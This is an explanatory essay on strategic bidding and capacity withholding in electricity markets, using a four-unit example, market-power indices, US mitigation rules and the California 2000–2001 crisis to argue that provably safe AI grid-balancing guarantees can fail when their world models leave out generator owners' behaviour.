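# Strategic bidding and market manipulation in provably safe electricity grid balancing

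## What does a physical model of the grid leave out?

Strategic bidding means choosing a power plant's price, quantity or declared availability for its effect on the market, instead of offering what the plant can do at what it costs to run. Economists and regulators have studied it since countries began to open their electricity industries to competition in the 1980s and 1990s. Provably safe grid balancing is a much newer idea, in which an AI system would take over some of the decisions that keep supply equal to demand, with a mathematical proof that it keeps the grid within safe limits. Any such proof is about a model of the grid. If the model includes the wires and generators but not the firms that own the generators, the grid can run short of power even when the proof is valid.

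### How an operator runs a market and a grid

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to equal consumption from second to second. Otherwise, the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its set value (50 hertz in Europe) and equipment starts to disconnect to avoid damage. A system operator keeps generation and consumption equal, which is called balancing. The operator usually owns none of the power plants and relies on companies to tell it what they can produce. It then decides the dispatch, which is how much each plant produces in each period (often five minutes or half an hour).

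In a wholesale market, each company submits offers stating a quantity in megawatts (MW) and the lowest price, in pounds per megawatt-hour (MWh), at which it will produce that quantity. The operator or a power exchange ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive, known as the merit order, and accepts them one by one until they cover demand. Under uniform pricing, every accepted plant receives the price of the last offer needed, even if it offered far less. Uniform pricing is useful because a firm too small to affect the price does best by offering at its own cost, since a higher offer risks losing profitable sales and a lower one risks running at a loss. If every firm is in that position, accepting the lowest offers selects the cheapest set of plants without anyone having to inspect their accounts.

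Forecasts can be wrong and plants break down, so the operator keeps adjusting output after the main market has closed, paying some participants to produce more and others to produce less. Britain's balancing mechanism pays each accepted participant the price it offered, rather than one price for everyone. Operators also keep spare capacity, usually enough to meet the N-1 security standard, under which the system must still serve all demand within its limits after losing any single generating unit or line.

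The operator also cannot choose which lines power travels along. Current divides among all the paths between producer and consumer according to the electrical properties of the lines, and the power-flow equations give the resulting flows. In the simplified version that many market calculations use, every point on the network has a voltage angle θ, and the line between points i and j carries (θᵢ − θⱼ)/xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The flows leaving a point must add up to its injection, which is generation minus consumption there. Solving these equations gives f = Hp, where p is the list of injections, f is the list of line flows, and H is a fixed matrix. The full equations are nonlinear and also include voltage levels and reactive power.

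Suppose three identical lines join three points in a triangle, and a plant at point 1 supplies 90 MW to customers at point 3. The direct line carries 60 MW, and the other 30 MW flows through point 2. If the direct line can carry only 50 MW, the operator has to change the schedule, which engineers call redispatch. It must move 30 MW of production from point 1 to point 2 to take 10 MW off the overloaded line. This puts the owner of a plant at point 2 in a strong position to raise the price that buyers pay.

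Put together, the operator's calculation is an optimisation problem. Choose an output gᵢ for each unit so as to minimise the total Σ bᵢgᵢ, subject to three kinds of constraint:

- total output equals total demand;
- each unit's output lies between zero and aᵢ;
- every line flow stays within its limit.

Here bᵢ is the price the owner offered and aᵢ is the capacity the owner declared available. Control rooms have long relied on this kind of software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on language models in the power sector, makes it a design rule that AI systems should leave all numerical work to such solvers. This is sound advice about arithmetic, but it does not make bᵢ and aᵢ more reliable, because the solver takes both as given.

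### A four-unit example

An invented system with four generating units is enough to show most of the behaviour that matters. Demand is 150 MW. Firm A owns two units, A1 and A2, and firms B and P own one each. No offer may exceed £150/MWh, and the network has no binding limits. If every firm offers its full capacity at cost, the hour looks like this:

| Unit | Owner | Capacity (MW) | Cost (£/MWh) | Dispatch (MW) | Earnings above running cost (£ per hour) |
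|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Firm A | 60 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| B | Firm B | 60 | 30 | 60 | 600 |
| A2 | Firm A | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| P | Firm P | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A1 and B run at full capacity and supply 120 MW. A2 supplies the remaining 30 MW and sets the price at £40, so customers pay £6,000 for the hour. Spare capacity is 60 MW: 10 MW left on A2 and all 50 MW of P. The largest unit is also 60 MW. If A1 or B fails, the other three units can produce exactly the 150 MW needed, so the system is N-1 secure but has no margin.

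### The proposal and where it stands

The idea that a verified AI controller might take over this work comes chiefly from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a £59 million ARIA programme, lists balancing electricity grids first among its examples of early demonstrations, ahead of supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. The energy tasks on its longer list are real-time dispatch, demand forecasting, keeping network models up to date and planning new transmission lines. The thesis describes all four in terms of physical quantities.

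Dalrymple (2025) argued in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that grid operators keep fossil-fuel plants running even when renewable energy is available because they do not know precisely how close they are to a blackout. He put Britain's spending on balancing at over £3 billion a year. A controller with proven limits could in principle reduce this spending by running the system with a smaller safety margin. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because much of the money is paid to market participants at prices they offered, and the savings depend partly on how they would price their services to a new controller.

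ARIA did fund some work on grids. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) describes two of the nine teams in the programme's applications strand. One, SAGEflex, set out to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption". His laboratory's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex* (PSAL Oxford), lists outputs including a method for coordinating large populations of such devices under network constraints and uncertainty, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady grid frequency by adjusting their power use.

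In November 2025 ARIA announced that it was abandoning a planned £18 million effort to train specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical applications, according to an update on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, but allowed the first-phase projects to run to completion. A grid demonstration would most naturally have come from the second phase. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director.

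Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, makes cybersecurity the initial focus. It keeps energy grid balancing among the uses that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and lists energy-system dispatch as a possible application. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will call for more applications before then. ARIA has meanwhile put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Provably safe balancing is therefore a research direction with no grid demonstration scheduled. ARIA attributed the change of focus to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change is not evidence for or against the idea working on a grid.

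### What the guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

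The world model is necessary because whether a controller's output is safe usually depends on the state of the grid. Raising A2 by 10 MW can be harmless on one afternoon and dangerous on another, and distinguishing the two cases requires a model of the grid. For the specification, Dalrymple suggests in his blackout essay requirements such as never letting voltage drop below a certain level or always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power. In his 2024 thesis, the general form of the guarantee is that for every condition C in a family I of plausible starting conditions, the probability that events take an unsafe course is at most p per cent.

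Under the definition, the world model should also include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, conservatively over-approximate them. An over-approximation allows every behaviour that can really occur, and perhaps more. If a wind farm's output will fall somewhere between 20 and 70 MW, a model that allows anything from 0 to 100 MW is a sound over-approximation. This safety margin makes the proof harder, because the controller must also cope with cases that never happen. Such models are scarce in any field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions, lists world models with formal guarantees as a promising direction and describes them as still challenging to construct.

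### Where the market enters

Let x be the physical state of the grid, u the controller's dispatch decision, and d everything that reaches the system from outside. A physical world model gives the next state x′ = f(x, u, d). The controller uses a policy π to choose u based on x and d. The verifier must show that the state stays within a safe set S as long as d stays within some set D.

Work on verified controllers for power systems follows this pattern. For example, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes how to rewrite a trained neural network as an optimisation problem whose solution is the worst violation of a grid limit anywhere in a bounded domain of inputs. If that worst case is acceptable, the network is safe throughout the domain. The certificate guarantees nothing outside the domain. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which presents the power grid as a model for governing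 AI in other sectors, includes in d sudden changes in renewable output, demand that varies with the weather, and outages that happen together.

Weather does not depend on which controller runs the grid, so one can build D from years of weather records collected under the old controller and use it to certify a new one. Outage records may not carry over in the same way, because the operator usually learns of an outage from the plant's owner, who may have a strategic reason to report one.

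In a market, d also contains the offers bᵢ and the declared availabilities aᵢ. Owners choose these for profit, knowing or gradually learning how the controller behaves. So d is no longer an outside input. It has the form d = β(π, x, z), where z is the owners' private information, such as fuel costs and contracts, and β describes how they respond. Changing the policy π can change d even if the weather, the machines and the demand stay the same. For example, a controller that pays a premium for capacity it calls at short notice gives owners a reason to hold capacity back until the controller needs it urgently.

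This means the theorem's premise may not hold on the real grid. The theorem "if d stays in D, the grid is safe" remains true, but if D came from records of how owners behaved under the previous operator, the new controller may itself push d out of D. Probabilistic guarantees have the same problem, because the verifier computes the p per cent under one distribution of offers, and the offers come from a different one once the controller is running.

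In the four-unit example, suppose the engineers build D from a period in which firm A always declared both its units available. Every dispatch in D passes the N-1 test, though narrowly. Now firm A declares A2 unavailable, although no machine or line has failed. The remaining units can still produce 170 MW, enough for the 150 MW of demand. But if A1 or B then fails, only 110 MW is left and 40 MW of demand goes unserved, even though the power-flow equations, the solver and the proof are all correct.

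A subtler version of the problem affects one of the specifications that Dalrymple proposed in 2024. It limits the probability that someone suffers harm under the AI controller that they would not have suffered had the AI done nothing. The test runs the world model twice, with and without the controller, using the same values for all the unknown factors. This sensibly avoids blaming the controller for a storm. But if the modeller treats the owners' offers as unknown factors, the offers are also identical in both runs. A shortage caused by firm A changing its declaration in response to the controller would then appear in both runs or in neither, so it would never count against the controller.

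An offer that changes because of the controller is an effect of the AI system on its environment, so the framework's definition already requires the model to cover it if it bears on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of such an effect, noting that a million safe miles by a self-driving car may stop being good evidence once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Their point is about road tests, but it applies equally to a proof whose model holds the drivers' behaviour fixed. They also accept that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as sensors, and they suggest representing people by sets of possible behaviours. The omission is in the grid models that engineers already have, most of which were built for a different purpose and contain no owners.

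The same paper gives a general bound on the risk from errors in a world model. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With half-hourly steps and an ε of 0.001, that is about 95 per cent over a day and 71 per cent over a week. Using the bound requires an estimate of ε. For wind forecasts, a long record can provide one. For offers, ε depends on how owners respond to the policy being certified, and no record of that response exists before deployment.

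Dalrymple's other safeguard is to monitor the system after deployment. In the blackout essay he says that the guarantee holds only while the real setting is consistent with the mathematical model, and that operators would check this continuously. Monitoring would catch firm A's declaration, since the operator receives it directly. But by then the system has lost its N-1 security, and any backup controller that takes over inherits the same 170 MW. Whether firm A would make such a declaration with a working plant depends on what it would earn from it.

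## When does it pay a generator to hold back capacity, and how is that measured?

With honest offers, firm A in the four-unit example earns £1,200 an hour, all of it from A1, so it loses nothing by withdrawing A2. If the firm declares A2 unavailable, the operator has to run P for the missing 30 MW, and the price rises from £40 to £100. A1 then earns £80 on each of its 60 MW, or £4,800 an hour, which is four times what the firm earned before, even though it sells a third less electricity.

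This is physical withholding. Economic withholding pays even better here. If firm A offers A2 at just under £100, the operator still uses it before P, so A2 produces the same 30 MW as before but at a price of almost £100, and firm A earns about £6,600. Asking for more would reduce its earnings. If the firm offered everything at the £150 limit, the operator would use B and P in full first, and firm A would sell only 40 MW and earn £5,200.

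| | Honest offers | A2 offered just under £100 | A2 declared unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (£/MWh) | 40 | about 100 | 100 |
| Customers pay (£ per hour) | 6,000 | about 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Firm A earns (£ per hour) | 1,200 | about 6,600 | 4,800 |
| Running cost of all units (£ per hour) | 4,200 | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| Capacity available (MW) | 210 | 210 | 170 |
| Demand unserved if A1 or B fails (MW) | 0 | 0 | 40 |

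Customers pay the same under either strategy, but the system remains N-1 secure if A2 is overpriced and loses that security if A2 is withdrawn. A controller whose specification covers only security of supply could therefore accept the high offer but not the false declaration.

Economic withholding by a slow-starting unit can weaken the system almost as much as a declared outage. A unit that prices itself out of the schedule may be cold and need hours to start, so it is of little use when another unit trips. ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026), written by the internal monitor of the grid operator for six north-eastern US states, excludes offline units with long lead times from its real-time test of whether supply is sufficient.

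The other firms can meet demand without firm P only while A2 is available. Withdrawing A2 leaves them 30 MW short, so P can offer at £150 and be certain of selling. A1 would then earn £7,800 an hour, so physical withholding may become the better strategy if firm A expects P to react.

### When withholding pays

Suppose a firm sells q megawatts at price p, and withdrawing w of them, which have a running cost of c, raises the price by Δp. The firm gains (q − w)Δp on the megawatts it still sells and loses (p − c)w on those it withdraws. For firm A the gain is 60 × £60 = £3,600 and the loss is zero. A separate owner of A2 would gain nothing by withdrawing it, because it would have no other plant selling at the higher price, but it could still earn £1,800 an hour by raising its offer.

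Larger firms therefore have more to gain from withholding, but the *2025 State of the Market Report* by Potomac Economics (2026), New England's external market monitor, lists other influences. Prices react more strongly to withholding when demand is high or a local area is congested. Good information helps a firm judge when to withhold. Forward contracts reduce the incentive, because a firm gains nothing from a higher market price on electricity it has already sold at a fixed price. If firm A had sold 60 MW in advance, withdrawing A2 would earn it nothing. If it had sold 100 MW, it would have to buy at least 10 MW back at the market price and would want that price to be low. Some incentive can remain even then, because today's market prices eventually affect the price of the next contract.

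### Measuring market power

Economists commonly measure a firm's power over price with the Lerner index, L = (p − c)/p, where p is price and c is marginal cost, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour. For A2 at £100, L is (100 − 40)/100 = 0.6. California ISO's *Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (1999) presented the Lerner index alongside a markup index, M, which divides by cost instead of price and is 1.5 in this case. Since L = M/(M + 1), either index can be calculated from the other, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the markup.

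The theory behind the index starts from residual demand, R(p) = D(p) − S(p), which is what remains for one firm after its rivals have supplied S(p). The firm chooses p to maximise (p − c)R(p). Setting the derivative to zero gives R + (p − c)R′ = 0, and therefore

(p − c)/p = 1/ε, where ε = −pR′/R.

Here ε is the elasticity of residual demand, the percentage of its sales that the firm loses when it raises the price by 1 per cent. If ε is 5, the most profitable Lerner index is 0.2, and a plant with a marginal cost of £40 would offer at £50. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, wrote the condition as p − c = q/(S′ − D′). The margin grows with the firm's own sales, q, and shrinks as rivals (S′) and customers (D′) respond more strongly to price. Sheffrin treated the customers' response as negligible, which leaves rivals' spare capacity as almost the only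 limit on the margin. Between £30 and £100, firm A's rivals have nothing more to offer, so its residual demand stays at 90 MW whatever it charges in that range, and only P stops it from going higher.

Estimating an elasticity requires detailed offer data, so monitors also use simpler tests based on capacity. A firm is pivotal if demand cannot be met without it. Firm A is pivotal, because B and P have only 110 MW between them. The residual supply index (RSI) gives the same comparison as a ratio:

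RSI = (total supply − the firm's supply) / demand.

The index is 110/150 = 0.73 for firm A, exactly 1.00 for firm B and 1.07 for firm P. Sheffrin argued that a yes-or-no test misses the considerable market power a firm can still have when it is just short of being pivotal. She suggested, as a starting point for discussion, that the index should exceed 1.10 in at least 95 per cent of the hours in a year, with the extra 0.10 allowing for possible collusion. She also subtracted from the seller's capacity whatever it had already contracted to customers.

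Even a threshold of 1.10 can be too lenient. If a separate firm owned A2, its RSI would be 170/150 = 1.13, which passes, yet that firm could raise the price from £40 to £100. The index counts P's 50 MW as replacement supply but does not adjust for P's running cost, which is two and a half times as high.

ISO New England's version of the index adds reserve requirements to demand in the denominator. If the operator in the four-unit example needs 60 MW of reserve to remain N-1 secure, the total requirement is 210 MW and every firm is pivotal, including P. Tightening a security standard without adding capacity therefore gives more owners the power to dictate prices, which matters when choosing the margin in a safety specification.

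### Why market shares mislead

Competition authorities usually begin with market shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, and US regulators typically regard a value above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Ten equal firms give an HHI of only 1,000, yet each is pivotal when demand reaches 95 per cent of their combined capacity, because the other nine can supply only 90 per cent. Firms' ability to raise prices therefore changes with demand over the day, even though their shares stay the same. In most industries, customers could postpone purchases or sellers could draw on stock, but neither helps much on a grid.

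Real markets show the same gap. In California's peak hour in 2000, the largest supplier had about 8 per cent of supply, with an RSI of 0.86, according to Sheffrin's figures. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives an average HHI of 714 in 2025 for PJM, a US market that serves more than 67 million people. Yet three suppliers were jointly pivotal in its day-ahead market on 95.3 per cent of days, up from 49.5 per cent in 2024, mainly because there were more days of very high demand.

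New England's HHI is lower still, at 407, yet Potomac Economics found at least one pivotal supplier in 16 per cent of hours in 2025. For the same year, the internal monitor found one in 32.6 per cent of five-minute intervals in the real-time market and 4.1 per cent of hours in the day-ahead market. The two monitors differ over how often to run the test, which plants to count as available and how to treat nuclear plants, which Potomac Economics excludes because withholding them would be costly. Because the measured frequency depends on these choices, a specification that limits how often a supplier may be pivotal must also define how to test for it.

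### Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark

Structural tests identify firms that could raise the price, and monitors check whether any did by recalculating prices with every offer replaced by an estimate of cost. The benchmark price in the four-unit example is £40, so an actual price of £100 is 150 per cent above it. ISO New England's monitor found that offers raised prices above such a benchmark in 2025, by 2.7 per cent in the day-ahead market and 5.9 per cent in the real-time market. Both figures were close to zero in 2021. Puller also compared actual prices in California with simulations of Cournot competition, in which each large firm chooses its quantity taking the others' quantities as given, and of joint monopoly. This helps to distinguish firms acting alone from firms acting together.

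A benchmark that uses the capacity owners declare can miss capacity withheld by declaring it unavailable. With A2 declared unavailable, the competitive price of the remaining units is £100, which is exactly what customers pay. P sets that price at its own cost, so its Lerner index is zero. The calculation therefore shows no markup, even though this case is the worst for security.

Monitors also estimate withheld capacity directly. ISO New England's monitor takes the megawatts that would have been profitable at the market price and subtracts the megawatts offered at or below that price. The result averaged 1.3 per cent of capacity in 2025 and did not rise when reserves were low. This suggests that plants priced little capacity out of the market, but the measure would miss firm A's best strategy. When A2 offers at just under £100, it sets the market price, so none of its capacity counts as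 withheld. The price benchmark does catch this case, which shows why the monitor recommends reading its measures together.

To detect physical withholding, Potomac Economics looks at outages and capacity reductions that last less than about a week, since longer ones would cost the owner too much in ordinary hours. If these were strategic, they should become more common when demand is high, especially among large suppliers. In New England they generally became less common as demand rose. Forced outages and other reductions increased modestly at the highest demand levels, which Potomac attributed largely to heat waves, and the three largest suppliers generally had lower rates than the rest. Potomac found no significant evidence of withholding. Demand exceeded 23 GW in only 0.4 per cent of hours. The overall pattern is good evidence against routine withholding, but it would not necessarily expose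 a single false declaration on one critical afternoon.

### Automatic limits on offers

Many US markets automatically test offers before they can set the price and replace those that fail, which the industry calls mitigation. PJM concentrates on local market power, which arises when a transmission line is full and only a few plants can relieve the congestion. Its three-pivotal-supplier test removes the supplier being tested and the two largest other suppliers of relief, then checks whether the remaining suppliers could still provide enough. If they couldn't, the supplier fails and PJM can cap its offer at a cost-based level.

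Removing three suppliers at once is a demanding standard. James Bushnell, Scott Harvey, Benjamin Hobbs and Shmuel Oren, in a 2013 report quoted in *System Market Power Discussion*, objected that a firm can fail the test even when it faces strong competition, and that passing requires an extremely large surplus. They also gave reasons why the test might not be too strict in practice. One was that, as with A2 and P, suppliers differ in what it costs them to relieve a constraint, and no workable method accounts for those differences.

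California has used a different method to find plants to test. *Report on Performance of California ISO's Local Market Power Mitigation Mechanism* describes running the market software twice, once with only the network limits considered competitive and once with all network limits. A plant that produces more in the second run is benefiting from a limit that few rivals can relieve. The operator can then replace the plant's offer with a lower one, but never lower than its estimate of the plant's variable cost plus 10 per cent.

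New York and New England use conduct-and-impact tests. The conduct test compares an offer with a reference level, the operator's estimate of a competitive offer for that unit. If the offer exceeds the reference level by more than a set margin, the impact test calculates how much the offer changes the market price. The operator generally intervenes only if the offer fails both tests, but New England skips the impact test for several categories that mostly affect side payments to individual plants.

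Suppose the conduct threshold for A2 is £20 above its £40 reference level. An offer of £99 fails, and would also fail any sensible impact test because it raises the price by £59, so the operator replaces it with £40. Firm A can respond by offering A2 at £60, which passes, and earn £3,000 an hour, two and a half times its honest earnings. Thresholds therefore limit the abuse but don't remove it. They also don't prevent a false declaration of unavailability, because an unavailable unit has no offer to replace. In the dispatch problem, mitigation constrains bᵢ, but the owner still sets aᵢ.

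Grid operators rarely intervene. In 2025, New England's operator replaced offers in 399 of the 1.9 million asset-hours subject to the rules, or 0.02 per cent (one asset-hour is one generator running for one hour). PJM capped offers in 1.4 per cent of unit-hours in real time to deal with local constraints. These low rates could mean that firms behave well, that the threat of mitigation deters them, or that the tests are too lenient.

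There is evidence that the tests let some abuse through in PJM. Monitoring Analytics judged the energy market's results competitive overall because the units that set prices usually offered at or near cost. But it also found that units with local market power offered above cost in 17.1 per cent of the intervals in which they set the price. Owners can submit both a cost-based and a price-based schedule, and PJM's software sometimes selects the price-based one even after the owner has failed the test. PJM has no mitigation for system-wide market power, and overcharging was serious on some days despite the good average results. Suppliers that were jointly pivotal across the whole system set real-time prices more than $100/MWh above cost on 156 days in 2025, up from 88 in 2024.

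California had the same gap in its rules. California ISO's *Draft Opinion on System Market Power Mitigation* (2019) followed analyses showing that the day-ahead market as a whole had failed a three-pivotal-supplier test in some hours of 2018. High prices alone are poor evidence of withholding. In New York, Potomac Economics (2025) found the third quarter of 2025 consistent with competition even though energy prices had risen by 35 to 53 per cent in a year.

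### When a high offer is legitimate

The cost of the next megawatt-hour does not include some costs, such as starting the plant. If P costs £900 to start and the operator needs 30 MW from it for a single hour, P must recover £30/MWh on top of its running cost of £100/MWh. An offer of £130/MWh would only break even, yet a Lerner index based on running cost would be 0.23. Some markets avoid this problem by letting plants submit start-up costs separately. New England does this and tests those costs against a much looser threshold of 200 per cent.

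Hydroelectric plants and batteries are harder to judge. Water or charge used now is not available later, so the true cost of producing is mostly the later revenue given up. A battery owner who expects to sell for £100 this evening and cannot recharge before then is right to refuse £40 at noon. An operator that forced the sale at noon would lower the price for an hour and leave the grid without the battery at the peak. The same applies to oil-fired plants with limited fuel on site. ISO New England estimates what their fuel is worth by forecasting each plant's most profitable schedule over the next seven days, and adds the result to the reference level. This is reasonable, but the reference level then depends on a price forecast, and a large firm may be able to influence the future prices that determine its own reference level.

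Market power mitigation has also been applied when it was not warranted. On 24 December 2022, New England's system wrongly replaced the offers of nine units in one company's portfolio for several hours, which significantly affected the market. Potomac Economics still recommends testing each hour separately, so that mitigation stops once it is no longer justified. The region's day-ahead reserve market, which opened in March 2025, had a conduct threshold that could be as low as about $2/MWh, although sellers' costs were often above $20. The rules frequently caught small suppliers that were unlikely to have any market power, often when demand was low or moderate.

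Scarcity is the most difficult case. If demand in the four-unit example rises to 211 MW, all four units run at full capacity and some demand is still unmet. The price rises to the £150 limit because customers are competing for too little electricity, and even P has a Lerner index of 0.33, although no one is withholding capacity. The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* argues that most empirical work on market power in electricity misapplied such price-cost margins. The objection is strong at peak demand, when a margin above running cost can be competitive, but much weaker when a plant that could run at a profit stands idle. PJM triggered shortage pricing in 147 five-minute intervals in 2025, more than half of them during a June heatwave. To tell whether such a price reflects real scarcity, an operator needs to know whether every plant that could have run was running,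 and much of that information comes from the plants' owners.

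## How much of California's 2000–2001 crisis was strategic behaviour?

In the summer of 2000, California's wholesale electricity prices were four to five times what they had been in the previous two summers. A dry year had cut hydroelectric supply from neighbouring states. Scarcity and higher costs explain part of the rise, but economists argued for years over how much of the rest came from firms holding back capacity or asking for higher prices than they needed.

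### A market that left buyers exposed

California opened its wholesale market in April 1998 and split its operation between two organisations. The Power Exchange held a daily auction for each hour of the following day and handled about 85 per cent of sales. California ISO ran the transmission network, bought reserves and operated a real-time market for differences between scheduled and actual production or use. A firm that departed from its schedule paid or received the real-time price for the difference, with no further penalty.

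Three large utilities still served about 90 per cent of retail demand, but they had sold most of their gas-fired plants to five companies from outside the state. The rules required the utilities to buy their customers' power in the two spot markets, so they had bought very little of it at prices fixed in advance. The state had also frozen the retail price of energy at roughly $60/MWh. Planners expected wholesale prices of about $30/MWh and intended the utilities to use the difference to pay off older investments. Once wholesale prices passed $60/MWh, the utilities lost money on the power they bought, and the frozen retail price gave most customers no reason to use less.

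The main protection against high prices was a cap on the real-time price, which was $750/MWh until July 2000, then $500, and $250 from early August. Buyers would not pay more a day ahead than the real-time maximum, so the cap also limited prices in the Power Exchange. But it did not apply in other western states, and California ISO would pay more than the cap in an emergency. Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, wrote that generators knew this. Some probably stopped scheduling their power in advance, hoping for a better price at the last minute, which would have caused more emergencies.

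### How the crisis unfolded

The average day-ahead price rose from $27/MWh in April 2000 to $132 in June, $175 in August and $386 in December. In March, the California Energy Commission had forecast that no month of the year would average more than about $45.

- **June 2000:** Blackouts hit 97,000 customers in the San Francisco Bay Area during a heatwave.
- **December 2000:** California ISO declared its first statewide Stage 3 emergency, which meant that reserves had fallen below 3 per cent.
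- **January 2001:** The Power Exchange closed, and a state agency took over most of the utilities' wholesale buying. Blackouts affected several hundred thousand customers.
- **March 2001:** Two days of blackouts affected 1.5 million customers.
- **April 2001:** Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the three utilities, filed for bankruptcy.
- **June 2001:** The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity, extended price caps across the western states and required sellers to offer their power. Prices returned to normal by September.

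The main economic studies cover the summer of 2000, but most of the blackouts came the following winter and spring. By then gas prices had risen much further, many plants were out of service, and some suppliers may have been unwilling to sell to utilities that might not pay. The winter blackouts happened when demand was about 28,000 MW, far below the 1999 summer peak of about 43,000 MW, so plants that could not or did not run were central to the blackouts. The studies do not establish how many of those plants' owners were acting strategically.

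### What scarcity and costs explain

Joskow and Kahn estimated what prices would have been in a competitive market, using public data on demand, fuel costs, imports and plant efficiency. Their figures for August 2000 show how much of the rise had ordinary causes:

| August 2000 | Average price ($/MWh) |
|---|---|
| Competitive estimate with 1999 imports and free emission permits | 58 |
| With actual 2000 imports | 87 |
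| With permits at $35 per pound as well | 105 |
| Actual day-ahead price | 166 |

The price in August 1999 was about $32, so even the first row includes a large increase, mainly because demand and gas prices had risen. Net imports then fell from an average of 6,539 MW to 3,162 MW, and older gas plants in California had to make up the difference.

The permits covered emissions of nitrogen oxides in the Los Angeles area. Their price rose from $1–2 per pound early in the year to about $35 by late August. Most plants emitted a pound or less for each megawatt-hour, but some gas turbines emitted more than six, which added over $200/MWh to their costs. Low imports increased the permits' effect because the operator needed the dirtier plants more often. At 1999 import levels, the same permit price would have added $10 to the August estimate instead of $18.

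With permits at $35, these factors account for slightly more than half of the price rise between August 1999 and August 2000. Owners were right to include the price of permits in their offers even if they had received them free, because they could have sold them instead of using them.

Costs can also be manipulated. FERC's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) describes how Reliant, one of the five generating companies, bought and sold many times the gas it needed in rapid bursts. The staff estimated that this raised the price of gas in southern California by $8.54 per million British thermal units in December 2000, which adds about $85/MWh to the cost of running a plant that burns ten million units per megawatt-hour. Most of the estimated effect of Reliant's trading came after the summer, so it does little to change the August figures, but it makes winter gas prices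 a poor measure of competitive prices. Traders at five companies also admitted giving false prices to the publications that compiled gas price indices.

### How much came from market power

The best-known estimate comes from Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*. For each hour from June 1998 to October 2000, they ranked California's gas-fired plants by running cost and calculated what the price would have been if every owner had behaved competitively. To account for unpredictable breakdowns, they averaged 100 calculations for each hour, each with different random outages. They also used traders' bids to estimate how much imports would have fallen at a lower price.

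Spending on wholesale power between June and October rose from $2.04 billion in 1999 to $8.98 billion in 2000. They divided it as follows:

| | 1999 ($ million) | 2000 ($ million) | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs in a competitive market | 950 | 2,428 | 21% |
| Competitive earnings above those costs | 708 | 2,101 | 20% |
| Market power | 382 | 4,448 | 59% |

The second row is what cheaper plants earn when a more expensive plant sets the price, as A1 does in the four-unit example with honest offers. It would exist even if no one had market power.

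Borenstein and colleagues found that, at any given level of demand on California's gas plants, the percentage markup was roughly the same in 2000 as in the two previous years, so the 59 per cent does not mean that firms became greedier. Demand on those plants was high more often in 2000. In late summer it averaged 10,007 MW, up from 5,690 MW a year earlier, although total demand had risen by only 6 per cent. Most of the difference came from lower imports.

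Higher costs then raised the dollar markup. If half the price is markup (a Lerner index of 0.5), a plant with a cost of $30 sells at $60, and one with a cost of $75 sells at $150. The markup rises from $30 to $75 even though the index stays the same. Market power would therefore have cost far less without the drought and the rise in fuel costs, but these would still have more than doubled spending even without market power. The percentages are a good account of where the money went, but they don't measure how much of the crisis removing any one cause would have prevented.

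The estimate covers every departure from competitive pricing, including those caused by bad judgement or confusion in a new market. Borenstein and colleagues attributed most of it to market power because the markup was large when supply was tight and was close to zero in winter and early spring, when supply was plentiful. If the calculation had left out some of the plants' costs, the markup should have appeared in those months too.

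### The missing output

Joskow and Kahn also looked for withholding directly, by comparing each plant's output with its capacity. They examined 96 hours in June 2000 when the real-time price covered the running cost of almost every gas plant and no transmission bottleneck stopped southern California plants from sending power north. June was a good test because owners normally finish maintenance before the summer and could not yet have known how high prices would go.

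| Owner or controller of plants in southern California | Capacity (MW) | Average output (MW) | Not producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES/Williams | 3,967 | 2,735 | 31% |
| Dynegy | 2,834 | 1,492 | 47% |
| Reliant | 3,790 | 2,492 | 34% |
| Duke | 717 | 675 | 6% |

In total, 3,913 MW was missing. Up to 1,326 MW of it could have been held as reserves for the operator, leaving nearly 2,600 MW unexplained, or close to a quarter of the plants' capacity. Similar plants had historically been unavailable only about 7.5 per cent of the time. In northern California the reserves were large enough to account for the whole gap, so Joskow and Kahn drew no conclusion there.

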